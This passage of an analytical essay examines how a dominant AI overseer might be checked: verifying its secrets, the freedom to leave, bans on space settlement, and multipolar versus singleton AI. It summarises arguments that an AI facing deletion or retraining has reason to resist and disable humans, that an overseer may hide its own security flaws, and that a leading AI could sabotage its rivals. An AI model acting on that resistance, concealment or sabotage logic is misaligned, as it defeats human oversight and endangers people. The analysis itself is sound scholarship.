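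An overseer hiding evidence of its own mistakes could give the same answer. If honest and dishonest overseers are equally likely to refuse a given request, a refusal doesn't help the weaker mind tell which kind it is dealing with. The total amount withheld might help, but the overseer can cite attention hazards as a reason to hide that too.

Flaws in the overseer's own security are the hardest case. If the overseer alone prevents a catastrophe, a flaw that lets someone disable it is as dangerous as a weapon. The same flaw may also be the best evidence that nobody should rely on the overseer. Both a conscientious overseer and a self-serving one would therefore hide it. Bostrom mentions that opponents of secrecy might raise this worry about human governments, arguing that a government becomes dangerously unaccountable when it justifies drastic measures with secret information. In the late 1970s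 a similar belief led the American magazine *The Progressive* to publish hydrogen bomb secrets despite a legal challenge from the government.

### Which remedies survive a large gap in ability

An expiry date requires the least skill to check, because anyone can see whether the library opened on the promised day, though they can less easily tell whether the documents are complete and genuine. When the overseer withholds a document, it could publish a short code computed from the text, and readers could later check that the released version matches. If even the overseer could not find a second text with the same code, this would expose later tampering, but not a document that was false from the start. Some dangers are also permanent, so an honest overseer cannot promise a release date for the design of a weapon if no defence against it is possible.

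Independent review is much more demanding for the reviewers. A harmless-looking theorem might lead to a weapon in ten steps that no human would think of. The overseer could set out each step so that a simple program can check it, which would let a far less capable reviewer confirm that the danger is real. But this proof would not show that the overseer has disclosed all its other secrets, or that it could not have released a safer version. Human reviewers would also be vulnerable to persuasion. Bostrom warned in 2011 that a superintelligence able to communicate with its human gatekeepers only by text might talk its way out of confinement. Reviewers who receive all their evidence from an overseer are in a similar position.

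The reviewer could be a digital mind that reports its verdict and then forgets everything else, like the inspector that Bostrom and Shulman proposed for private computers. This limits leaks, but if the reviewer runs on the overseer's hardware, the overseer can rewrite the report. The reviewer would need a computer that the overseer does not control, and would have to be capable enough to notice deception. An overseer has the most reason to restrict minds that meet both conditions.

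Disclosing information to several trusted parties avoids relying on one reviewer. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency" for surveillance systems, in which several independent parties must give permission before the system operates and each decision-maker sees only the information they legitimately need. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to this, but leaves open how likely it is to work in practice. Adding parties makes the truth harder to suppress, but also makes leaks more likely. If each of a hundred reviewers independently has a 1% chance of breaking silence, the chance of a leak is about 63%. That is a disaster if the secret is how to create a plague, but a safeguard if it is a crime by the overseer.

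Requiring several parties' permission restrains a human government because officials need other people to cooperate. An overseer that can overrule everyone can ignore a refusal, unless the other parties control something it physically needs to operate. If they do, it is not fully dominant. They would have to secure that control before the overseer gained its power, because afterwards they could get it only if the overseer let them.

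Bostrom treats rediscovery as a reason why censorship fails. Rediscovery is also a check that does not depend on the overseer's honesty, because a mind that works out a withheld result for itself can see whether the result was dangerous. The mind needs enough compute to do this, and a place to think where the overseer cannot interfere. An overseer that caps compute and forbids exit removes this check, and can say that it does so to keep the secret safe.

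## 2014–2025: whether an overseer should let others leave

A mind beyond the overseer's reach could check secrets and also live under different rules, so those who stayed behind could see how that turned out. Political thinkers valued the freedom to leave as a check on human rulers long before anyone worried about superintelligence. But writers on space settlement later worried that people who leave might endanger everyone else or undo whatever good the ruler had achieved.

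### How the freedom to leave restrains a ruler

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people can respond to a worsening organization by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining, which he called voice. The threat of exit makes complaints harder to ignore, but departures can weaken voice. Service on Nigeria's state railway stayed poor even though customers could switch to lorries, because those who cared most about quality had already switched, leaving few people to complain, and the state covered the losses. Hirschman also noted that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile.

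An overseer would be in much the same position as the railway. It would need neither taxes nor labour from its subjects, so it would lose little when they left and would have little reason to behave better. But those who left would be safe from it, and their example might influence those who stayed. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that a totalitarian world state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might make it more stable. Its rulers could avoid all change, which is easier than working out which changes threaten them. A thriving colony outside their control would make that policy riskier.

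In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people differ too much for any one society to be best for all of them. His "framework for utopia" lets people found communities with almost any rules, however strict, as long as members may leave. A community that takes more from its members than it gives them will tend to lose them to others. Nozick wanted a central authority to stop communities from conquering one another and to enforce the right to leave. He saw a difficulty when members owe their community something, for example if it paid for their education in return for a promise to use it there. An overseer could make a similar claim on a mind it had taught, but such a debt justifies asking for repayment more easily than it justifies permanent confinement.

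Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, developed a similar idea in the essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). He imagines like-minded people settling separate islands and living by their own rules. A central government called UniGov prevents wars between islands, deals with harms that spread from one to another, and ensures that children learn about the alternatives and residents can leave. Without UniGov, an island could stop its residents from leaving. Central power can therefore be compatible with the freedom to leave, and an overseer could spend most of its effort protecting that freedom.

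But residents can leave an island only for another island, so they would have nowhere to go if UniGov itself turned bad. In Hirschman's terms, they have voice against UniGov but no exit from it. An overseer that ran an archipelago would similarly protect its subjects from one another's communities but not from itself.

### Hanson's argument that rulers will forbid settlement

*The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* (Hanson, 2021) predicts that a strong world government would be tempted to ban settling other stars. Hanson expects such a government within a few centuries, because human organizations have kept growing and people are reluctant to abandon regulation even when it keeps failing, as in the war on drugs. Many futurists already want global rules to limit population growth, economic competition or the drift of human values. He expects artificial life to make these problems more pressing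 by speeding up natural selection.

Independent colonies would undo the central government's solutions. A colony could let its population explode, let its values drift, or outcompete industries at home. Its independence would lower the status of the central government's leaders. The government could try to keep tight control, but colonies could not wait years for permission to act, and distant colonists could not take part in government as equals without slowing it down for everybody. If even one group permanently escaped control and began to expand, it could cancel all the government's successes elsewhere. Hanson calls this the "single failure problem" and thinks it gets worse as colonies become more numerous, distant and advanced. Banning settlement beyond a manageable distance would be simpler than controlling the colonies.

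Hanson presents this as a forecast of what rulers will want and does not defend the ban. He also speculates that if some UFOs are alien craft, their makers have probably stopped their own people from expanding for millions of years and have come to enforce the same rule on us. He says we can expect the conflict in our own future even if no UFO is alien. The argument above does not depend on aliens, but without them the essay has no example of a ban that lasted.

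An AI overseer would share only some of these motives. It might not care about status, and it might find colonies easier to manage if it could send copies of itself on the ships, as some later proposals suggest. But if it relied on limits to population or competition, it would have the same reason as a human government to fear a colony that dropped those limits.

A ruler might also ban settlement out of self-interest. *Governments Might Prefer Bringing Resources Back to the Solar System*, an essay for the research group Arb, points out that a government seeking power gains nothing from settlements it cannot govern. It might prefer to send machines to extract another star's resources and bring them home, provided the machines cannot found their own society. Moving the resources would waste some of them, and a large settlement could probably defend itself better than the machines could. But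 the government would keep control, and there would be no independent star systems to fight one another. An overseer that wanted peace and one that wanted everything for itself might therefore adopt the same policy.

### The arithmetic of a single failure

If *n* colonies each have a probability *p* of escaping control, and their fates are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

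If *p* is one in a million, the total probability is about 0.1% for a thousand colonies, 63% for a million, and more than 99.99% for ten million. To keep it below 1% with ten million colonies, the government would have to reduce *p* to about one in a billion.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If all the colonies ran the same software under the same conditions, they might all stay loyal or all escape together, and ten million would be hardly riskier than one. Uncertainty about *p* also affects every colony at once. If there is a 90% chance that good design makes escape impossible and a 10% chance that *p* is one in a million, the chance of at least one escape among ten million colonies is about 10%. An escape also has to last, and if neighbouring colonies stop 99.9% of escapes in time, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from over 99.99% to about 1%.

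Neighbours would have to do this because help from the centre would arrive too late. Torres (2018) illustrates the delay in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* with Gliese 581 d, a planet 20.4 light-years from Earth. If a colony there started to build a forbidden fleet, Earth would find out 20.4 years later, and its order to stop would arrive almost 41 years after the work began. A ship sent with the order at a quarter of the speed of light would arrive 102 years after the work began. If the colony's industry doubled every ten years, it would have grown about 17-fold before the order arrived and nearly 1,200-fold before the ship did.

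Within the solar system, distance is much less of a problem. In *Brightening the Skies*, the planetary scientist Ian Crawford (2022) points out that a message takes at most about 20 minutes to reach Mars and about five hours to reach Pluto. In 1787, when Americans drafted their federal constitution, news from New Hampshire might have taken weeks to reach Georgia. Hanson's argument therefore supports a ban on settling other stars far better than a ban on settling other planets.

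Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, explains that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to provide "authorization and continuing supervision" of private groups in space. Distance would make that supervision difficult. Nobody has established what the requirement would mean for a settlement on Mars, and a mission to another star would complicate it further, especially one using technology that few governments had. Under a strict reading, a state that could not supervise such a mission should not authorize it, and the result would be close to Hanson's ban.

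The formula also applies to the ban. If a million groups try to slip past the blockade, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. A reader of Hanson's essay made this point with North Korea, which thousands of people escape each year despite the strictest emigration rules in the world. The reader asked what sort of tyranny could reduce that number to zero forever. The overseer could reduce the number of attempts by also limiting compute and knowledge, even for people who never meant to leave.

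### Whether settlement would lead to war

While Hanson's rulers fear for their policies, Torres argues that settlement would endanger everybody's lives. As people spread to different worlds, natural selection and self-modification would turn them into different species, with different cultures and possibly no common language. Some might doubt that others were conscious. They would find it hard to trust one another, so each would arm itself for defence, and its neighbours would take this as preparation for attack. Scholars of international relations call this spiral the "security dilemma", and it can lead peaceful parties into war.

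Torres considers two ways to keep the peace and thinks both would fail. One is a government, as the philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in the 17th century, but over such distances its police would arrive years too late. The other is for civilizations to deter attacks by threatening to retaliate. But with billions of species, a victim might not know who had attacked it, and defences have often lagged behind new weapons. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), Torres's paper, concludes that "the longer the delay, the better", according to a blog post about it.

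Torres and Hanson both assume that no government can control distant settlers. If they are right, a central overseer cannot make settlement safe by governing from home, so in practice it must choose between letting people leave and making them stay.

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Ćirković (2018) disputes several steps of Torres's argument. He thinks natural selection made humans aggressive, and that minds which no longer evolve biologically could lose this aggression. This is one of his weaker points, because minds that copy themselves can still compete.

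His military argument is stronger. An attacker has to send everything across interstellar space, while the defenders have all their forces and supplies at home. Unless one side has far better technology, he expects the defender's advantage to be overwhelming. Plunder would make no sense, because desperate defenders could destroy most of what the attackers came for, and because billions of stars would be undefended even if settlers had claimed 99% of the galaxy. He also doubts that anyone could build a weapon capable of destroying a galaxy. By his calculation, scattering the Milky Way's stars would require converting the mass of more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy, and would take tens or hundreds of millions of years.

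Ćirković also asks which distances Torres has in mind. Delays of minutes or hours within the Solar System are trivial. Delays of years or decades are comparable to those ancient empires coped with, particularly if people live much longer. He thinks only delays of thousands of years or more would have the effects Torres attributes to space settlement in general.

His moral objection is that the argument would justify repression on Earth too. If diversity leads to war, and technology will make people on Earth extremely diverse, a government should suppress diversity here first, because enemies on Earth can easily reach one another. Torres could reply that a government on Earth can let people differ and still stop them from fighting, but that no government could do this between stars. The objection therefore succeeds only if diversity is dangerous even under effective policing.

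### Deudney's warning and the federal reply

The political scientist Daniel Deudney makes a longer case against space settlement in *Dark Skies* (2020), which concentrates on the Solar System. As Crawford summarizes it, Deudney fears wars over resources, wars between colonies and Earth, and asteroids redirected as weapons. In the longer term, he fears that settlers' descendants might have little in common with humans and might wipe them out.

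Deudney also fears that space colonies would threaten freedom on Earth. A world government with no outside enemies would have little need for armed force, but once independent colonies existed, the threat from them could push even a free government towards tyranny. On this view, a ban on settlement protects people at home from their own ruler by removing an excuse for repression. It also removes the outside world, which Caplan argues makes it harder for a tyranny to stagnate safely. Deudney told Crawford that he wants people to wait for at least the next several centuries, not to stay on Earth for ever.

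Crawford agrees that a lawless expansion would be extremely dangerous, but he attributes the danger to the lawlessness rather than to expansion itself. He argues that humanity needs some form of world government anyway to deal with threats on Earth, and that a federal one could expand to include colonies. Each colony would join when it was founded, run its own affairs, and leave shared matters such as peace to the federation. His model is the United States, which grew from 13 states to 50 without any of them becoming totalitarian. He acknowledges that the country fought a civil war and could still become an autocracy.

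Federation offers colonists protection from local tyranny that independence may not. Deudney and the astrobiologist Charles Cockell expect conditions in space to favour tyranny within individual colonies. The space advocate Robert Zubrin has replied that people will not choose to move to unfree colonies. Crawford answers that most immigrants to the United States moved to a country that already had a government to guarantee their freedoms. Cockell adds that a totalitarian state might found its own colonies. Somebody who leaves an overseer might therefore end up under a local ruler, and their children might have no way to escape. Alexander's UniGov is meant to solve this problem.

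A colony that belongs to Crawford's federation from the start has never left the centre's reach, so the federation is not a form of exit. It also depends on messages arriving within hours. A federation spanning 20 light-years would face the delays in the Gliese 581 example, and Crawford does not claim that his model would work at such distances.

### Disasters that could spread between stars

Settlers on other worlds could survive an asteroid impact or a nuclear war on Earth. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that they would be no safer from disasters that spread. Self-replicating machines might find and destroy every civilization in the galaxy. Hypothetical "strange matter" might convert everything it touched into more of itself. In "vacuum decay", a disturbance would tip empty space into a more stable state, and a bubble of destruction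 would expand at the speed of light, too fast for anyone outside it to see it coming.

Stone then applies the same arithmetic as in the single-failure problem. If such disasters are possible and any settled star system might start one, then with enough systems and enough time it is practically certain that one will. The argument hardly depends on the motive, though Stone thinks the most likely one is a wish to end suffering on an astronomical scale.

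To prevent this, a government would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers and be impossible to overthrow or evade. It would also have to know every route to disaster, observe everyone who might take one, and have the power to stop them. Stone says that these last requirements "basically describe God", and concedes that the arrangement sounds authoritarian. Stone would ban interstellar travel until humanity has solved the problem of governing a galaxy. A single early launch might not ruin the plan, because faster ships could later overtake the settlers.

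How much this supports a ban depends on which disasters are possible. Stone guesses how likely each of ten dangers is to be possible and how likely it would be to end a galactic civilization. If the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one danger is both possible and deadly to such a civilization is over 99%. But that figure depends heavily on self-replicating machines, hostile superintelligences and aliens. Without those three it is about 74%, and most of that comes from vacuum decay, which Stone considers 50% likely to be possible. One reader replied that most of the disasters either allow a defence or rest on doubtful physics. A ban on leaving would also not protect against aliens or collisions with other universes.

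Another reader suggested that ships flying apart at nearly the speed of light could put some people permanently out of danger. In a static universe, a bubble of vacuum decay expanding at light speed would eventually catch any slower ship, though it would take 100 billion years to reach one that had a lead of a billion light-years and was moving at 99% of the speed of light. Because the universe is expanding, the bubble would never reach sufficiently distant ships. Some people might therefore survive, though everyone nearer to the bubble would die.

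Space settlement makes survival more likely if disasters can be contained. *Space settlement and the time of perils* (Rendall, 2024) considers a hostile superintelligence that attacks other worlds by tricking them into listening to its broadcasts. Some civilizations might survive because they had cut off all communication or given up modern technology. With enough settlements, the future could still be large even if only a minority survived. For example, if each of a thousand colonies has an independent 1% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is over 99.99%. But more colonies also mean more possible sources of disaster, so the case for a ban on settlement depends on whether one colony's mistake can kill all the others.

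### How easy defence would change the case

Assadi uses the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands to show how strong defence can free a group from competition. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers from good land on the continents, but could not reach the most remote islands until ships improved. The sea protected the islanders as a strong defence would, and some still live as hunter-gatherers. Stars might offer similar isolation, and in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe may separate groups of galaxies completely. Assadi does not claim to know whether defence will win in the long run.

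He also gives a lower bound for the chance that competition, rather than anyone's choice, will determine the future. It is the product of three probabilities: that there is no world government, that independent powers do not coordinate strongly without one, and that defence has no strong advantage even then. He gives no numbers, but if each probability were 50%, the bound would be 12.5%. If settlement made a world government impossible and left the other two unchanged, the bound would rise to 25%. But if defence between stars were certain to have a strong advantage, the bound would be zero with or without a world government.

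If defence were easy, most of the reasons for banning people from leaving would disappear. Settlers could not conquer the people they had left, so the wars Torres describes, and many of those Deudney describes, would be unlikely. The overseer could not conquer the settlers either, so the freedom to leave would give people lasting protection from the overseer.

Vacuum decay would remain a danger, because no fortress stops it. So would Yudkowsky's "hell polis", whose victims nobody outside could rescue.

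### Whom a ban on leaving protects

A ban on leaving protects third parties when those who leave could seriously harm people who have not accepted the risk, and when no milder measure would prevent it. Vacuum decay would meet this test if physics allowed it and a settlement could trigger it. So would the departure of people who plan to take captives, because a community's right to leave does not include a right to take unwilling people with it. Crawford's American example includes a similar case. The Southern states tried to leave the federation over slavery, and letting them go would have left millions of enslaved people in their power.

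Hanson's reasons for a ban mostly fail this test. A population explosion around another star harms people at home only if the colonists can return and take their resources. Otherwise, it only frustrates the ruler's hope that everyone everywhere will follow the same policy. Competition with home industries is a poor reason too, because the people at home could refuse to trade. Losing status, or resources that nobody has yet claimed, harms only the ruler. Value drift is a harder case, because a colony's descendants might become cruel. But they might also just become different, and a ruler who treats every difference as a danger could forbid anyone to leave.

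How the overseer treats its own expeditions would be some evidence of its motives. If it forbids starships because a powerful experiment far away could destroy everything, it should accept the same limit on its own distant machines. If it sends out machines capable of the same experiment, but no settlers, it must explain why it trusts the machines more. It may have a good answer, such as a design that others can inspect, but if it doesn't, it is probably protecting its monopoly.

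The security arguments for a ban on leaving are much weaker for settlements within a few light-hours, where an overseer can detect trouble and respond quickly. If it forbids those as well, it needs a further reason. An overseer could also let people settle nearby first and see whether the conflicts Torres and Deudney predict arise, at far less risk than a launch to another star.

A ruler can lift a ban on departure later, but may be unable to reverse a decision to let people leave. This favours waiting, provided the wait has an end. Stone expects particle physics to settle eventually whether vacuum decay is possible. If it is not, a ban based only on that danger should end. Deudney's proposal to wait several centuries sets a time to reconsider, but a policy of delaying for as long as possible does not. People living under such a policy could not tell whether the ban was a temporary precaution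 or permanent confinement.

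## 2024–2026: the case for many independent AIs

Between 2024 and 2026, several writers argued that a multipolar world, where nobody needs an overseer's permission to leave, would be safer as well as freer. Some thought trade could keep humans and AIs at peace. Others wanted to spread AI so widely that no company, government or machine could dominate.

### A game in which each side does best by attacking

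*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (first draft 2024), starts from the fact that the law treats AIs as property. A company may copy, alter or delete its AI, or take away its hardware, and the courts and police will back the company. So for now, humans are in the position of an overseer towards AIs.

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think this arrangement will endanger humans once AIs can make and carry out long-term plans. If an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, the owner would prefer an AI with 80% overlap and will want to delete or retrain the first one. Either would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to resist. Resisting would bring in the government, so the AI also has a reason to disable humans in general.

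The article models this as a game between two players, humans and AIs. Each can ignore the other or attack. Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently, because a partial attack would invite retaliation. For humans, this includes shutting AIs down or retraining them. In each cell below, the first number is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
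|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Whatever the humans do, the AI does better by attacking. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if they attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't. The humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects to be deleted.

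The result depends on the very high payoff assumed for a one-sided attack. If that payoff were only 2,500, each side would do best to leave the other alone, as long as it expected the other to do the same. Salib and Goldstein chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

### Why trade might change the result

An obvious remedy is to forbid humans to delete AIs. In the game, humans then exploit the AI and get 3,500, while the AI obeys and gets 1,500, because rebellion would bring it only 1,000. But this peace is fragile, because the law has to raise the AI's payoff above 1,000 and still leave humans with more than the 3,000 they would get by ignoring it. If a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, transferring any amount between 1,000 and 2,000 from humans to the AI meets both conditions, but no transfer does if the attack is worth 3,999.

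Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the AI's protection later, since everything the AI gains from it is a loss to them. An overseer that guaranteed weaker minds a minimum amount of compute would be tempted to withdraw that guarantee for the same reason.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose different rights for AIs: to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Companies already have all three. An AI could design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals, and both sides would gain. A court can enforce a contract for one vaccine, but a contract not to destroy each other would be worthless because no court would survive to enforce it.

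In the game, each side earns 3 from every honest trade. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5,001, more than a successful attack would have brought.

This calculation makes peace look easier than it is, because it gives an attacker 5,000 in total, as if attacking wiped out everything it had earned by trading. If the attacker keeps those earnings, past trade does not deter an attack. Each side will compare the 5,000 with what it can still earn by trading, so peace lasts only while both sides expect at least 1,667 more trades.

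They must also care about trades far in the future. Salib and Goldstein leave this out and write that including it would generally just mean more rounds. But if each trade is worth only a fraction *δ* of the one before, an endless series of trades is worth

3 / (1 − *δ*),

which exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, the two sides can discount the future by up to about 20% a year and still prefer peace. With one a month, they can discount it by less than 1% a year. If the value falls by 0.1% from each trade to the next, even endless trade is worth only 3,000, and attacking is better from the start.

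Suspicion could cause a war even when trade is worth more. As Salib and Goldstein point out, mutual attack is still a stable outcome of the game with contracts, because a side that expects an attack does best to attack too. If future trade is worth *V* and the other side will attack with probability *q*, trading is better only when

(1 − *q*) × *V* > 1,000*q* + 5,000(1 − *q*).

If trade is worth 5,100, a side should attack as soon as it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 9%. That threshold rises to 83% if trade is worth 10,000. Salib and Goldstein want humans to grant the rights before AIs become dangerous, partly to show that humans intend to cooperate.

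Evidence from human conflicts gives some support to the idea that trade encourages peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traded for a long time have less violence between them today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But none of these people could have replaced the other side with copies of themselves, as an AI might be able to do.

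### When one side can take everything cheaply

Salib and Goldstein intend their argument for AIs of "moderate power", whose abilities are roughly human, within a wide margin. They accept that it fails for an AI that could easily defeat humans and had nothing to gain from trade. They write that "We are dead either way" if the first AI to be considered for rights is that strong.

Between these extremes, the weaker side's prospects shrink gradually. In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side then expects 40% from war, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. More generally, if the AI wins with probability *p* and the war destroys a fraction *c*, the AI expects

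*p* × (1 − *c*)

and won't accept less. With *p* at 99% and *c* at 1%, it expects about 98%, so humans can hope to keep at most 2%. With *p* at 99.9% and *c* at 0.1%, they can hope for 0.2%. An overseer's *p* is practically 1, so what others can keep by bargaining depends on how much damage they could do while losing.

The benefits of trade depend on what the stronger side is short of. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to do it, even though the accountant needs a full hour, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI that is short of chips might pay humans to maintain its servers, even if its robots could do it better, because controlling the robots uses chips. But if the AI is short of energy, which humans need to stay alive, it may do better without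 them.

By this reasoning a weaker digital mind is worse off than a human, because it runs on computing hardware, which is likely to be what an overseer wants most. Suppose the weaker mind can use a computer to do work worth $10 an hour, and the overseer can use the same computer to do work worth $15. Even if the weaker mind handed over everything it produced, the overseer would gain $5 more an hour by seizing the computer, and would soon recover the cost of seizing it if that cost were low. To be safe, the weaker mind would need to do some kind of work with less hardware than the overseer needs, or have an overseer that values it for its own sake.

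Contracts also need a court that neither side controls. An overseer could provide one for disputes between weaker minds, but nobody could enforce a judgment against the overseer. Property would last only as long as the overseer respected it. A mind might own computers and sell what they produced, but the overseer could reassign them at any time. Forecasts of wages and investments after superintelligence therefore assume either that no agent is dominant or that the dominant one chooses to respect property.

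Salib and Goldstein worry that AIs might use their new wealth to become overwhelmingly powerful. They suggest that the law could forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight, or from investing in weapons or political influence. AIs might also have to record what they use compute for, and would get no general right to privacy or to copy themselves. Humans could prepare a way to cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, which would hurt AIs much more than people.

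A cautious overseer might impose very similar restrictions on weaker minds. In return, the AIs in this scheme would get property and a court in which they could sue. But a world of independent powers might still restrict compute and information.

### How large a lead dominance requires

A balance between independent powers can last only if none of them becomes an overseer. Suppose that capability can be measured on a single scale, that all developers improve at the same rate, and that their AIs double in capability every *T* months. A developer with a lead of *L* months is then

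2^(*L*/*T*)

times as capable as its nearest rival. With a three-month lead and a doubling time of four months, that is 1.7 times. If the AIs double every week, the same lead makes the leader about 8,000 times as capable. Dominance therefore requires a doubling time much shorter than the lead.

If the capabilities of allies simply add up, two rivals together can outweigh a leader with a 1.7-fold advantage. It would take more than 8,000 rivals to outweigh a leader with an 8,000-fold advantage. Rivals have good reason to combine against a growing leader, because each can see that it might be the next to fall.

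*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that if current trends continue until AIs do as much research as humans, the AIs' research effort will then keep growing at least 25-fold a year. Forethought thinks this would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. But at that rate, research effort doubles about every 2.6 months, so by the formula above, a developer with a three-month lead would be only 2.2 times as capable as its nearest rival, and three rivals that far behind could together outweigh it.

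The doubling time could be shorter or longer than that. An AI might quickly rewrite the software around it, but training a new large model takes months, and building chip factories and power stations takes years. The leader's advantage shrinks if each improvement makes the next one harder, because doubling times lengthen, and it grows if each improvement makes the next one easier.

The leader also has to turn its advantage into control before the others catch up. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an essay on the first artificial general intelligence, predicts that if progress is fairly slow, this AI could not just melt its rivals' chips with tiny robots. It would have to break into their computers to sabotage their projects, and then monitor everyone to prevent new ones. Such an attempt could fail or lead to nuclear war, and the humans in charge might not dare to try. Buying all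 the rivals or winning elections would probably take too long if the lead lasted only a few months.

Good security makes any overseer less likely, because defences that stop a hostile AI from sabotaging its rivals also stop a friendly one. People who fear an overseer have a reason to race even if they cannot win, since a close second makes it harder for the leader to dominate. Racing would leave everyone less time to make their AIs safe.

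### The argument for spreading AI on purpose

In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues on political grounds against an overseer. Naam, a computer scientist and science fiction author, was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and moved to the United States at age three. He compares a "Singleton" world, in which safety depends on the flawless design of one AI, with a "Plural" world, in which almost everyone has access to powerful AIs that keep one another in check.

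He expects accidents and malicious users in a world of many independent AIs, as with every earlier technology. But he thinks plural societies have done the most for people's freedom and well-being, while concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the past century. In his view, fear of runaway AI comes mostly from thought experiments, so the burden of proof is on those who want a singleton.

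History supports this less clearly than Naam suggests. Free societies have many parties, companies and newspapers, but each society also has a government that can overrule any of them by force. These societies are good evidence for dividing power under enforceable law, and weaker evidence for having many powerful agents with no common authority. The closest precedent for the second arrangement is the relationship between states, which fought two world wars in the last century. There can be no historical record of human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it. But nobody has lived under a benevolent superintelligence either, so the case for one also rests on thought experiments.

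In the interview *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) argues that broad access lets people use AI to secure their own computer systems. Naam also argues that competition between several companies already reduces the risk of a monopoly, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce it further. People could also have AIs from different developers check one another. Naam accepts that open models will cause some damage, but thinks the proposed remedies could themselves lead to totalitarianism.

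He also says he would change his mind if he came to believe that a single AI model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction. His disagreement with supporters of an overseer is therefore largely about facts. If one AI could kill everyone and no number of others could stop it, his reasoning would no longer favour spreading AI.

A similar dispute concerns who should build superintelligence first. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, prefers a global pause in AI development, hopefully lasting decades. If that fails, he wants the companies that care most about safety to be as far ahead as possible. They would stop just short of superintelligence and use their lead for safety research, then release a hopefully safe superintelligence just before less careful rivals caught up. He gives leads of two and six months as examples. If capability doubled every four months, these leads would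 make the careful companies 1.4 and 2.8 times as capable as their rivals. The plan therefore need not produce an overseer, though it would give a few people the first chance to create one.

In his reply *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that this plan works out much the same as an openly domineering race. In both, a group that believes it is good tries to build the most powerful AI before anyone worse can. Buterin thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, and a race fails this test because every group can consider itself the good one. He says he has only medium confidence in these views.

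Buterin's objection is a strong reason to distrust anyone who volunteers to build an overseer. But it leaves open what a careful company should do when others will race regardless. If the company stops, somebody less careful takes the lead. Alexander's plan is meant for that situation.

To prevent any group from gaining such a position, Forethought suggests that governments spread data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across several democratic countries, and make sure that many parties, within and between countries, keep access to the most capable AI. Forethought wants these measures in place early because it thinks agreements to share power are feasible only before the explosion of progress begins.

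Such measures would give other parties control over something an aspiring overseer physically needs. If three countries each make one essential part, any of them can stop production of new chips. But they can't switch off the chips the leader already has, and their veto ends once the leader can make the parts itself.

A country can immediately cut the power to a data centre it hosts, but only if it really controls the site. If one AI runs and guards the data centres in five countries, spreading them out has achieved little. A company that provides AI through its own servers can also withdraw access at any time. Nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded, so it protects better against a monopoly but is a worse problem if it turns out to be dangerous.

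### What one rogue AI or one coalition could do

In a comment on Naam's essay, a reader called Rod Deyo objected that diversity isn't automatically good, and asked people to imagine a world with a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

Whether many AIs are safer than one depends heavily on how much damage a single AI can do. Suppose there are ten equally powerful AIs, each with an independent 10% chance of being hostile. The chance that at least one is hostile is 65%, and the chance that a majority are is about 0.015%. If one hostile AI is enough to destroy everybody, these ten are far more dangerous than a single overseer with the same 10% chance of being hostile. If hostile AIs need a majority to do lasting harm, the ten are more than 600 times safer than the single overseer.

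Having many AIs is no safer than having one if they all share the same flaw. But developers who build many AIs over time can learn from their early mistakes, provided those mistakes are survivable, whereas they may get only one attempt at building an overseer.

The most familiar objection to a multipolar world is that competition could wear away good values, as Bostrom feared it would among uploaded minds. How quickly this happens depends on how much those values slow an AI's growth. Suppose one AI gives 1% of its income to weaker minds and reinvests the rest, so it grows 1% more slowly than a rival that gives nothing. When the rival has doubled 50 times, to about 10¹⁵ times its original size, the generous AI is half a doubling behind, at 71% of the rival's size. If it had given away half its income, it would be 25 doublings behind and more than 30 million times smaller than the rival. Competition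 could therefore leave room for modest generosity, but not for large sacrifices, during a burst of growth that soon reaches physical limits.

Independent powers might also stop being independent. If six of ten equal AIs form an alliance, they can overrule the other four. All six would benefit from keeping newcomers weak, and they could cap others' compute for the same reasons a single overseer would, including good reasons. A weak mind outside the alliance would in effect face a single dominant power.

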